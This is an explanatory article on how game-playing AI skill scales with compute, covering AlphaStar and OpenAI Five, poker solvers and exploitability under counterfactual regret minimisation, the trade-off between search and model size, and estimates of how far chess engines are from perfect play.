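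The limit on heroes may not have been essential. In early training, using 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed learning by only about 20%. Berner and colleagues caution that the slowdown could worsen later in training.

### AlphaStar's progress on the human ladder

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games, then improved it for 44 days by reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from the results of its own games. DeepMind tested it at three stages on the game's official online ladder, where it played anonymously.

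After training only by imitation, AlphaStar had an average rating of 3,699 across the game's three playable races, above 84% of ranked players. After 27 days of reinforcement learning, it was in the top 0.5%. After 44 days, its ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, an average of 6,053, and it was above 99.8% of players. One point on this rating scale is worth about half an Elo point, so reinforcement learning raised the average rating by about 1,200 Elo.

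Three stages are too few to show the shape of the curve, and AlphaStar had done no reinforcement learning at the first. Between the other two, training time grew by only 0.7 of a doubling. DeepMind stopped the midpoint test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because players had discovered its identity. The midpoint rating may therefore be too low, which would make the later gain look too large. The final test had only 30 games per race, so each rating has a margin of error of at least 250 ladder points.

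### Training a league instead of one program

StarCraft II strategies often beat one another in cycles, which plain self-play can follow without making progress. DeepMind therefore trained a league of 12 programs with three different roles:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, played against themselves and past members of the league, especially those that were hardest to beat.
- **Main exploiters** trained to beat the current main agents. They resembled the adversaries that researchers later trained against KataGo, but the main agents could keep learning from them.
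- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat.

The exploiters did not need to be good all-round players. DeepMind regularly reset many of them to the version trained only to imitate humans, so that they would look for new weaknesses.

DeepMind trained smaller leagues on one map with one race to measure the effect of each role. Main agents alone reached an internal rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A point on this internal scale represents a smaller difference in skill than an ordinary Elo point. If the limit on training steps applied to each agent separately, the larger leagues also used more compute in total, which may explain part of the gain.

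Another experiment varied the opponents that the main agents trained against. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and games against difficult past opponents. These ratings barely reflect a large difference in how well the agents could still beat old opponents. With pure self-play, the lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46% over training, compared with 71% for the mixture.

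A single rating describes the progress of AlphaStar's main agents reasonably well, because newer ones consistently beat older ones. In the finished league, Vinyals and colleagues counted only about 200 rock-paper-scissors cycles among main agents alone, compared with about three million that included at least one exploiter. The ladder tests did not measure how well AlphaStar would play against people who could face it repeatedly and study its weaknesses.

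### Limits on speed

A program that can act much faster than a human could win StarCraft II through speed instead of better decisions. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 different actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar also had to move a camera around the map, as humans do, and took about 110 milliseconds to respond to new information. It set the time of its next observation in advance, an average of 370 milliseconds ahead, so it could react late to a surprise.

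Tightening the limit on actions weakened the program, as expected. Loosening the limit also weakened it, perhaps because it spent more of its training on controlling individual units and less on learning different strategies. A rating therefore depends on the rules for actions as well as on compute.

DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* describes the program as the first to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. This was a clear advance on OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of Dota 2. However, AlphaStar played on only four of the ladder's seven maps, because the map selection changed shortly before the test.

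### Measuring skill in units of compute

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) proposed a measure of skill, called intrinsic performance, that avoids choosing a rating scale. A program's intrinsic performance is the least training compute needed to reach the same score with a network of any size from a chosen family.

Suppose training a program to score 10 points in a shooting game takes at least 1 unit of compute, 15 points takes at least 2 units, and 20 points takes at least 40. A program that scores 20 then has an intrinsic performance of 40, even if its own training used 100 units. The measure resembles comparing two chess engines by giving the weaker one more time until it matches the stronger. It is useful when some points in a game are harder to earn than others, because a graph of the score would then have bends unrelated to learning.

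However, the definition guarantees a straight line, because intrinsic performance equals compute on the compute frontier. This is true whether a tenfold increase in compute doubles the score or barely changes it, so the measure can't show whether growth in skill is levelling off. It also can't predict scores higher than any program has reached, and its values change if researchers use a different training method.

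What remains open to testing is how performance depends on the size of the network and the amount of play. Hilton and colleagues found that this equation fits well after an initial period of training:

*I*^(−β) = (*N*c/*N*)^(α_N) + (*E*c/*E*)^(α_E).

Here *I* is intrinsic performance, *N* is the number of parameters and *E* is the number of steps of play. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. A larger network reduces the first term on the right, and more play reduces the second. When a small network has played for a long time, the first term is much larger than the second, so performance levels off even if play continues.

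Hilton and colleagues applied this method to a one-against-one version of Dota 2, using networks of very different sizes. They found that the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.76. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 5.8 times larger and trains on 1.7 times as much play. In Connect Four, the corresponding figures were 4.2 and 2.4. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact exponents, partly because they did not train networks separately for each compute budget. The Dota 2 result also comes from only one run of each network.

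In the same experiments, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training to use compute efficiently in Dota 2 as it did in a simple task of recognising handwritten digits. One possible reason is that Dota 2 has a longer delay between an action and its reward, which makes it harder to tell which actions helped. Making the digit task depend on rewards further in the future mainly increased the amount of training needed. Longer games could therefore require more compute to reach any given skill level without making gains in skill level off sooner.

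### A possible bend in one-against-one Dota 2

Hilton and colleagues also gave their Dota 2 programs TrueSkill ratings, which can show a bend that would not appear in intrinsic performance. The ratings rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, gaining about 1.6 TrueSkill points per doubling. If these points are worth the same as OpenAI Five's, the slope is about 150 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, lower than in Connect Four or Hex. That conversion is uncertain because the size of a TrueSkill point depends on how researchers set up the rating system.

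At high ratings, the programs fell below the line. Hilton and colleagues suggest that their family of networks had a maximum rating, and they tried two curves with such a limit. The table compares what the three fitted equations imply.

| | Straight line | Curve with a ceiling of 54 | Curve with a ceiling of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per doubling at a rating of 0 | 1.6 points | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Gain per doubling at a rating of 20 | 1.6 points | 1.1 | 1.1 |
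| Extra compute to go from 20 to 30 | 78 times | about 1,300 times | about 10,000 times |

The two curved fits agree closely at a rating of 20 but differ greatly beyond the data, which end at a rating of about 25. Hilton and colleagues had little confidence in either curve because they had few results at high ratings. These results are still the best evidence of how skill grows with compute in either game, since they cover many network sizes and roughly a two-million-fold range of compute. They suggest that skill grows almost log-linearly with compute at first and then more slowly. But any ceiling could come from the networks or the training method rather than from Dota 2.

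### Later work

The large projects produced few data points relating compute to skill, partly because training was so expensive. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still lists computing cost as an obstacle, citing OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. According to the review, OpenAI Five generated about 180 years of play per day on 128,000 processor cores and 256 GPUs, yet supported only about 15% of Dota 2's heroes.

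The most recent controlled evidence comes from two simpler, single-player games, Starpilot and Craftax. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* used Elo instead of intrinsic performance to predict the skill of larger training runs. As in one-on-one Dota 2, the largest runs fell somewhat below the fitted line. The largest Craftax run still more than doubled the previous best published score, after about 34 times as much play.

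Those largest runs used 10^19 operations, while OpenAI Five used more than 6,000 times as many. The study also estimates that the best network size in Starpilot grows as compute to the power 0.44. Hilton and colleagues had found exponents of 0.54 to 0.65 in the same game, using a different training method and a different measure of size. The researchers doubt that one scaling law holds across all games, so the results for Starpilot and Craftax are a weak guide to how much skill another tenfold increase in compute would add in Dota 2 or StarCraft II.

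## Compute, abstraction and exploitability in poker

Ratings in Go and video games depend on which opponents a program meets, and an untested opponent may do far better than those did, as the adversaries trained against KataGo showed. In two-player poker, researchers can compute, or at least bound, how much a program would lose to the best possible opponent. This lets them plot skill against compute without a pool of rated players, on a scale where zero means perfect play.

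This imaginary opponent knows the program's strategy, meaning how often it takes each action with each hand, but not which cards it holds. A good strategy has to mix its actions, because a player who bets only with strong hands reveals them by betting.

### Exploitability in a small game

Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins and losses count double if either player chooses scissors. The table gives the first player's winnings.

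| First player's choice | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Suppose that in a version of rock-paper-scissors, the winner of a round gains two points if either player chose scissors and one point otherwise, and the loser loses the same amount. If a player chooses rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points per round. No other reply wins more, so the player's exploitability is 0.6. A player who chooses rock 40%, paper 40% and scissors 20% of the time breaks even against every reply, so their exploitability is zero. If both players use this mix, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

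Poker favours one of the two seats, so even a perfect player loses money in the other. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, therefore define exploitability as

the best opponent's winnings − what that opponent would win if both sides played perfectly.

Researchers usually average exploitability over both seats and express it in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb per hand.

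### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced the method behind most strong poker programs, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). It is a form of self-play that keeps a running total, called regret, for each action at each decision:

1. Both players start by choosing every action equally often.
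2. At each decision, the algorithm calculates what every action would earn against the opponent's current strategy.
3. It subtracts what the player's current mix earns and adds the difference to that action's regret. In a game with many decisions, it weights the difference by how likely the cards and the opponent's actions are to lead there.
4. In the next iteration, each player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets.
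5. After many iterations, the algorithm outputs the average of all the strategies it has used.

In the scissors game, rock earns an average of ⅓ against an opponent who mixes equally, paper earns −⅓, and scissors and the equal mix both earn 0. Only rock has positive regret, so both players choose rock in the second iteration. Against rock, paper would have earned 1 and scissors −2, so the total regrets become ⅓ for rock, ⅔ for paper and −2 for scissors. The players then choose rock one-third of the time and paper two-thirds. Their strategies keep shifting, but their average strategies approach the 40-40-20 mix.

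After *T* iterations, exploitability is at most a constant divided by √*T*. Running ten times as many iterations cuts this bound by about two-thirds, and running a hundred times as many cuts it by nine-tenths. Plotted against iterations with logarithmic scales on both axes, the bound is a straight line. If only the iteration axis is logarithmic, the bound is a curve that flattens as it approaches zero. Games with more decisions have a larger constant and take longer per iteration.

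The algorithm's actual speed depends heavily on the version. CFR+, which the hobbyist Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, is much faster in practice. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after every iteration, updates the players in turn, and gives later iterations more weight in the average.

Brown shows that CFR+ can still be slow. Suppose three actions earn 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first iteration, all three are equally likely and the average payoff is about −333,333, which leaves the first two actions with almost identical regrets of about 333,333. CFR+ then needs 471,407 iterations to settle entirely on the second action. Giving later iterations more weight in the regrets reduces this to 970.

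Theoretical rates are also a poor guide to which method needs the least compute. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm point out in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique* that some other methods have much better guarantees than any version of CFR, yet developers have preferred CFR in practice.

### Solving a smaller game

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, up to five public cards appear during the hand, and the rules fix the size of every bet. The game has about 3.2 × 10^14 distinct decision points. By 2013, researchers had used CFR on games with up to 88 billion decision points, about 3,600 times fewer. They therefore relied on abstraction, which means they solved a smaller game and used its strategy in the real one.

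Card abstraction puts similar hands into groups called buckets, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way. Betting abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, so the program has to treat any other bet as one of these. Making either abstraction finer takes more memory and compute, which leaves less for the other.

How a program sorts hands into buckets matters as well as how many buckets it uses. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a pair of fours and a jack and ten of the same suit, which have almost the same average chance of beating a random hand, 57.0% and 57.5%. But the jack and ten more often become either very strong or very weak, so the two hands need different play. Gilpin and Sandholm had earlier found that grouping hands by their average chance worked better in small abstractions,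 while grouping them by the whole range of outcomes worked better in large ones. Johanson and colleagues also found that a program does better if it discards some earlier information and uses the freed memory to describe its current hand more precisely.

More iterations bring a program closer to equilibrium in the smaller game, but they can't restore distinctions that the abstraction left out.

### When a finer abstraction plays worse

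Waugh and colleagues tested the natural expectation that a larger abstraction produces a less exploitable program. They used Leduc hold'em, which has only six cards (two kings, two queens and two jacks), so they could compute exploitability exactly. The table gives their results, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, when both players use the same abstraction.

| Abstraction | Exploitability |
|---|---|
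| **Limit game: private cards the players can tell apart** | |
| None | 756 |
| King from the other two | 272 |
| King, queen and jack | 360 |
| **No-limit game: bets the players can make** | |
| All-in only | 238 |
| All-in or the size of the pot | 373 |
| All-in, half the pot, the pot or twice the pot | 94 |

Distinguishing queens from jacks made the program more exploitable, and so did adding a second bet size. An abstract game can have several equilibria, but choosing the least exploitable one hardly helped. Exploitability was still 358 when the program distinguished all three cards, compared with 272 when it treated queens and jacks as the same.

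Waugh and colleagues explain the problem with a small game in which a player has two actions and the opponent has four replies:

| Player's action | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Perfect play chooses A one time in nine and guarantees 5⅓ points. Suppose an abstraction contains only action B and reply 3. The player always chooses B, which guarantees 5 points in the full game, so its exploitability is ⅓. If a finer abstraction adds action A, the player switches to A, which earns 8 against reply 3. But in the full game the opponent can choose reply 4, which leaves the player with nothing. Exploitability rises to 5⅓ because the player has learned to exploit an opponent that lacks reply 4, a weakness the real opponent doesn't have.

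The same example shows how solving an abstraction more fully can make a strategy worse in the full game. CFR would start by choosing A and B equally often, which guarantees 3 points in the full game. As it ran, its average strategy would move towards A, and the guarantee would fall towards zero. Exploitability would fall steadily inside the abstraction while rising from 2⅓ towards 5⅓ in the full game.

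Measuring exploitability in limit hold'em was difficult because the usual calculation visits the entire game tree, which has about 10^18 states. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a faster way to find an opponent's best strategy against a given player. Using exact measurements, researchers found that the equilibrium of an abstract game is often not the least exploitable strategy the abstraction allows.

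A variant called CFR-BR looks for that least exploitable strategy by training the abstracted player against an opponent who can use the full game. Johanson and colleagues reported in 2013 that it can reduce exploitability to as little as a third of what ordinary CFR achieves with the same abstraction. This fits a theorem by Waugh and colleagues that refining a player's abstraction never makes the player more exploitable if the opponent has no abstraction. But CFR-BR has to work through the full game repeatedly, which abstraction was supposed to avoid.

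### Cepheus and the approach to zero

In 2015 Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin almost completely solved two-player limit hold'em without using abstraction. Their program, Cepheus, used CFR+ and over 900 CPU-years of computation, and its strategy fills 11 terabytes, according to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016). *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) gives Cepheus's exploitability as 0.986 mbb, less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand.

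An edge this small is hard to distinguish from luck. If the results of single hands have a standard deviation of 5 big blinds, even the best possible opponent would need about 100 million hands before its expected profit exceeded two standard errors. That would take 57 years of nonstop play at 200 hands an hour.

Further progress would take much more computation and barely change match results. If exploitability kept falling in inverse proportion to the square root of compute, reducing it to 0.1 mbb would take about 97 times as much compute, or some 87,000 CPU-years. CFR+ usually converges faster than that, so the actual figure could be far lower. The tenfold reduction would be clear on a graph with a logarithmic exploitability axis, but no opponent's winnings, averaged over both seats, could fall by more than 0.9 mbb.

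### Testing no-limit programs

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The two-player version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10^160 decision points, so nobody could compute a program's exact exploitability. Lisý and Bowling instead developed a test opponent called local best response, whose winnings against a program set a lower bound on that program's exploitability.

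The test opponent can query the program's strategy but cannot see its cards. It starts by treating all the program's possible private hands as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after each of the program's actions. For example, if the program bets twice as often with aces as with sevens, a bet doubles the odds of aces relative to sevens. The test opponent then picks the action with the highest expected winnings on the assumption that neither player will bet again, so a cleverer opponent could win more.

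Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs that used card abstraction, and a fifth that distinguished every hand but considered only two bet sizes. The table gives the test opponent's winnings in mbb. In the last two columns, the opponent only checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds, because it tended to place large bets too early.

| Program | Fold and call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets added | 56 bet sizes |
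|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| No card abstraction | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs lost more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Most of the losses came from card abstraction, since the test opponent could win heavily with bet sizes the programs were built to handle.

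The fifth program's weakness was its betting abstraction. An exact best response limited to the program's own bet sizes won only 90 mbb, but the simple test opponent won 2,403 mbb when it used other sizes. This program played with half as many chips as the others, so its loss isn't directly comparable to theirs. Its first two results also show the limits of the test, because the test opponent lost money to a program that a better opponent could beat.

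### Adding search to poker

The competition programs mostly looked up actions in a strategy computed in advance. Searching during play, as chess programs do, is harder in poker because a position has no fixed value when cards are hidden. In the scissors game, rock, paper and scissors are each worth zero against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix. A search that looks one move ahead using these values rates all three equally, so it could choose rock 80% of the time, which loses 0.6 points per round to an opponent who adapts.

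One way to search only part of a poker hand is to let the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest wherever the search stops. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) found that exploitability fell as the number of choices grew. The games searched were about 10,000 times smaller than they would have been if the search had continued to the end of the hand.

Another solution, used by the program DeepStack, is to estimate values from the probabilities of all the hands each player might hold. The *DeepStack* (2017) paper proves that, after *d* rounds of search, exploitability is at most

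(*d* + 1)*k*/√*T* + (2*d* + 1)*j*ε,

where *T* is the number of iterations in each search, ε is the error in the value estimates, and *k* and *j* are constants for the game. More search reduces only the first term. If the value estimates don't improve, the guarantee levels off at a height set by their errors.

This approach depends on the number of possible hands being small. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown noted that a hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different private hands. Each side in the board game Stratego has 40 hidden pieces, so Brown expected that game to need different methods.

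### How much larger a model search can replace

Noam Brown built the poker program Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University and later joined OpenAI. In an October 2024 talk reported by VentureBeat, he said that 20 seconds of thinking improved a poker program as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture on reasoning models, Brown (2026) illustrates the value of search with a 2017 paper he wrote with Sandholm.

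*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) measured exploitability in shortened versions of no-limit hold'em. Flop hold'em ends after the betting on the first three public cards, and turn hold'em ends after the betting on the fourth. The table shows exploitability in mbb before and after adding the paper's most effective search method.

| Game | Buckets | No search | With search |
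|---|---|---|---|
| Flop hold'em | 200 | 284 | 49 |
| Flop hold'em | 2,000 | 165 | 37 |
| Flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41 | 9 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 685 | 113 |
| Turn hold'em | 2,000 | 465 | 83 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 346 | 71 |

Finer abstractions reduced exploitability every time in these tests, unlike in Leduc hold'em. Search reduced it by a factor of four to six at every abstraction size. Search worked even with crude abstractions because they can be far better for estimating a game's value than for choosing how to play it. In one test, an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game produced a strategy that lost 112 mbb to its best opponent. Perfect play would lose 37 mbb, and the estimate from the abstraction was 35.

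In flop hold'em, interpolating between the rows suggests that adding search to the 200-bucket strategy reduced exploitability about as much as using 100 times as many buckets. In turn hold'em, a strategy with 100 times as many buckets was still three times as exploitable as the 200-bucket strategy with search. Extending the no-search trend suggests that matching search would take several hundred thousand times as many buckets, but the trend can't continue that far because the turn has only about 55 million distinct card situations, or 276,000 times the 200 buckets. With a bucket for each situation, no card abstraction would remain, and exploitability could fall close to zero.

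The factor for turn hold'em is therefore probably between 100 and 276,000. Brown's figure of 100,000 is possible, but these results support it only by extrapolation. The experiments also varied the number of buckets but not the length of training, so they can't test the second part of the claim. In Hex, which needs no card abstraction, Jones found a much more even trade-off, with ten times the training replacing about fifteen times the search.

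More search can also make a strategy more exploitable. A simpler search method was based on the assumption that the opponent had followed the precomputed strategy until the search began. It worked well in most of the tests, but in flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb.

### Matches against professionals

Claudico, Carnegie Mellon's program for a 2015 match, lost to four professionals by 91 mbb over 80,000 hands. Programs that relied more heavily on search then began to win:

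| Program and year of match | Computation before play | Hardware during play | Margin of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | Over 175 core-years for its main network's training data | One graphics card | 492 mbb over 44,852 hands |
| Libratus, 2017 | 3 million core-hours (about 340 core-years) | 1,200 processor cores | 147 mbb over 120,000 hands |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Under $150 of computing | 28 processor cores | 48 mbb over 10,000 hands |

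According to Brown's slides, training Libratus cost about $100,000, although Fortune (2019) reported 15 million core-hours, five times Brown's core-hour figure. Even at the lower cost, Pluribus was more than 600 times cheaper to train, and it played a harder game, against five human opponents. Much of the saving came from better algorithms, including searches that did not need to reach the end of the hand.

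The margins can't be used to rank the three programs, because each faced different professionals. Pluribus also played six-player poker, where, unlike in the two-player game, playing an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a player won't lose on average. Two-player exploitability therefore doesn't measure how close Pluribus came to perfect play.

### Winnings and exploitability can disagree

The top three programs in the 2016 computer competition finished within 24 mbb of one another in their direct matches. Local best response, the test opponent Lisý and Bowling used, beat the two of them it played by thousands of mbb. Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition, but in Lisý and Bowling's tests it was the least exploitable of the four competition programs that used card abstraction. The test opponent found large weaknesses that the other competitors were not exploiting.

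Even a perfect measure of exploitability wouldn't predict winnings against ordinary opponents. In the scissors game, a player who chooses rock 80% of the time wins 1.4 points per round from someone who always plays scissors. Switching to the equilibrium mix reduces the player's exploitability from 0.6 to zero, but it also eliminates these winnings. Brown said in the 2025 interview that equilibrium play in poker likewise protects against every opponent but wins less from weak players than a strategy designed to exploit them. Poker developers have generally chosen equilibrium play.

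Skill can therefore improve smoothly when measured by results against other programs but not when measured by exploitability. Waugh and colleagues observed that the program with the largest abstraction had, roughly speaking, won the computer competition each year, even though their experiments showed that a larger abstraction could be more exploitable. In those years, more compute brought fairly steady progress against rival programs, which shared many of the same weaknesses, but it did not guarantee progress against an opponent who looked for those weaknesses.

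## How far the strongest programs are from perfect play

Full-size chess and Go have no practical equivalent of poker's exploitability measure. Nobody knows the correct result of most positions, so the evidence of how far programs are from perfect play is indirect. Estimates of a perfect chess player's rating range from about 3,600 to almost 4,900.

### What draws imply about the ceiling

The belief that chess is a draw with perfect play is nearly universal, according to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. If it is true, a program needs only to avoid losing mistakes to draw against any opponent. Suppose it draws a fraction *D* of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. It scores *D*/2, so the perfect player leads by

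400 × log₁₀(2/*D* − 1) Elo.

| Draws against a perfect player | Score | Gap in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 798 |
| 10% | 5% | 512 |
| 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 72% | 36% | 100 |
| 90% | 45% | 35 |
| 99% | 49.5% | 3 |

Stockfish's 2017 match against AlphaZero fits the fourth row, with 72 draws and 28 losses. If AlphaZero had been playing perfectly, no later program could have been more than about 100 Elo stronger than that version of Stockfish under the same conditions. Two years later, the Stockfish project estimated that Stockfish 11 was 150 Elo stronger. Such estimates can be inflated, but this one suggests that AlphaZero still had room to improve.

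Felten's post for Princeton CITP estimates the gap to perfect play from an error rate. A player who makes a result-changing mistake on 1% of moves averages one such mistake every two 50-move games. Felten assumed that half the games would be free of mistakes, which gives a score of at least 25% against a perfect player and a gap of less than 200 Elo. If the mistakes were independent, about 61% of games would be free of them, and the gap would be at most 145 Elo.

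Fogelson and colleagues point out that in a game without draws, playing strength against a fixed opponent could grow without limit. A program that goes from losing one game in 10 to losing one in 100, and then one in 1,000, gains roughly 400 Elo each time. These gains can continue indefinitely only if the opponent leaves a way to win in every game. If the opponent plays an unbeatable game one time in a million, no player can lead it by more than 2,400 Elo.

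The highest possible score is much lower against a perfect opponent, even in games without draws. In Hex, the first player can always win, so a program that starts half the games can score at most 50% against a perfect player. This limit explains why performance plateaus at perfect play in small games.

### Estimates from error rates

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, compared the moves of human players with those preferred by the chess program Rybka 3. A statistical model converted the differences into an average error per move, measured in pawns and scaled down when one side was already well ahead. The error was 0.088 for players rated 2,200 and 0.057 for players rated 2,700. A straight line through the results gives

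rating = 3,571 − 15,413 × average error.

At zero error, the line gives a rating of 3,571, the source of the "under 3,600" figure for perfect play. The line was based on a range of only 500 rating points, and the estimate extends it 870 points beyond that range. Regan also checked the figure using draws. If a player rated 2,800 can draw one game in fifty against a perfect player, the perfect player's rating can't exceed about 3,600.

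Regan, a computer scientist, returned to the question in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of seminar notes. The newer results depend heavily on the definition of perfection:

| Measure and data | Implied rating of perfect play |
|---|---|
| Zero average error, straight line, late 2024 | 3,193 |
| Zero average error, curved line, January 2025 | about 3,500 |
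| Complete agreement with the engine's first choice | above 5,000 |

The last definition is too strict, because two leading engines pick the same move in only about three-quarters of positions at the search depths Regan used. Counting 75% agreement as perfect play gives a rating between 3,500 and 4,000.

A more basic problem with all these figures is that the engine judging the moves plays at only about 3,100 to 3,200 in this mode, so it can count a stronger player's good moves as errors. Regan therefore warns against relying on the data alone for any estimate above 3,100. A ceiling near 3,600 could be due as much to the engine's limits as to those of chess.

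Regan's preferred argument in 2025 was again based on draws. It defines a "top-class" player as one that can score at least 25% against every possible opponent. Regan considers it plausible that Stockfish 17 meets this standard in games with two hours per side plus 30 seconds per move, if it varies its moves slightly. Without variation, an opponent who knew the program could steer it into positions where it makes mistakes. If Stockfish is top-class, no player can be more than about 200 Elo above it, which leads Regan to a range of 3,500 to 4,000. The argument's weak point is that the 25% figure is a judgement, not a measurement.

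### Adding up the gains from more search

Laskos estimated the rating of perfect play from Houdini 3's shrinking gains per doubling of search. Laskos fitted a curve to the measured gains, extended it to infinitely many doublings and added up the remaining gains. The first estimate was 4,877 Elo, 1,707 points above Houdini's rating on CCRL's list for slow games. After measuring two more doublings, Laskos lowered the estimate to 4,810.

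In the version of the fit with 12 doublings, the gain from doubling number *n* is

323/(0.060 × *n*^1.59 + 1) Elo.

This method gives perfect play a finite rating only because the exponent, 1.59, is greater than 1. The gains also shrink so slowly that more than a third of the remaining 1,700 points come after the hundredth doubling. By then Houdini would be examining over 10^33 positions per move, so no experiment can test that part of the curve.

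Another forum user added up the gains predicted by Laskos's simpler rule of thumb and got a ceiling between 4,541 and 4,593. The rule is unreliable for such long searches, but both formulas fit the measured gains well and still give ceilings about 300 points apart, so the measurements are weak evidence for where the ceiling is.

The matches between copies may also have exaggerated Houdini's gains. If the gains against outside opponents were only two-fifths as large, as in Alsakka's chess tests, perfect play would be rated around 3,830, about 660 points above Houdini instead of 1,640. That rating is within Regan's range, though the conversion is very rough.

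If perfect play were rated 4,810, it would also be about 1,000 points above Stockfish 17.1 on CCRL's blitz list. By the draw formula, Stockfish would then draw fewer than one game in 150 against a perfect player. That seems unlikely for a program so hard to beat, although the blitz list and the list Laskos used are not strictly comparable.

### Why the lists disagree

Each rating list has its own zero point, thinking time and openings, so the same program can have very different ratings:

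| List in 2026 | Stockfish 18's rating |
|---|---|
| CCRL, Fischer Random chess | 4,093 |
| Stefan Pohl | 3,875 |
| CCRL, Chess324 (another shuffled variant) | 3,829 |
| Schröder, short games | 3,804 |

The two CCRL figures come from the same update by Banks, and the others come from Stefan Pohl Computer Chess and Schröder. The highest and lowest figures differ by 289 points, nearly three times the gap that Felten thought separated AlphaZero from perfect play. Regan's 3,571 is on a different scale, the one used for human tournament players. A rating of 3,800 on a computer list therefore does not disprove a ceiling of 3,600 on the human scale.

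### Felten's forecast

In 2018 Felten estimated the rating of the best version of Stockfish at around 3,400 and AlphaZero's at perhaps 3,500, and took 3,600, a figure from Regan's research, as the highest possible rating. The top rating had been rising by about 50 points a year, so Felten expected growth to stop after a couple of years.

Ratings kept rising. Stockfish 12 alone gained about 130 Elo in 2020, and Stefan Pohl's list shows steady progress since then:

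| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 (June 2023) | 3,811 |
| Stockfish 17 (September 2024) | 3,846 |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | 3,875 |
| Stockfish 19 (September 2026) | 3,905 |

That is a gain of 94 points in just over three years, or about 30 a year. An October 2026 development version had reached 3,914. Growth on this list is slower than the 50 points a year that Felten described, but it has not stopped. The ratings come from matches against Stockfish 19, so they may overstate progress against unrelated programs. Stockfish 19 won about 34% of its games against Stockfish 16 and lost 8%.

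In the Stockfish project's own tests, the reported gain over the previous major version fell slightly, from up to 50 Elo for Stockfish 16 to up to 44 for Stockfish 19. The ratio of game pairs won to game pairs lost fell more, from up to 12 to a little over three. The falling ratio is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the releases were not equally far apart and the test conditions may have changed.

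The top rating on CCRL's Fischer Random list barely moved, and Stockfish's gain there was also too small to measure. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 4,081 in the December 2025 list from CCRL (2025), and Stockfish 18 was rated 4,093 nine months later. Over the same period, the rating of another program, Torch v4, fell by 9 points though the program had not changed.

### Why decisive games returned

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a long match called the Superfinal. Results from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* show draws becoming much less common, although the programs were getting stronger:

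| 100-game Superfinal | Opponent | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 2021 | Leela Chess Zero | 19 | 74 | 7 |
| 2023, second match | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 2024–25 | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

The main reason is the choice of openings. According to the African Chess Confederation, the engines had become so strong that organisers needed openings that gave one side a large advantage to separate them. The programs take turns playing the better side. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) notes that the programs had almost no freedom to choose the opening in the 2024–25 match.

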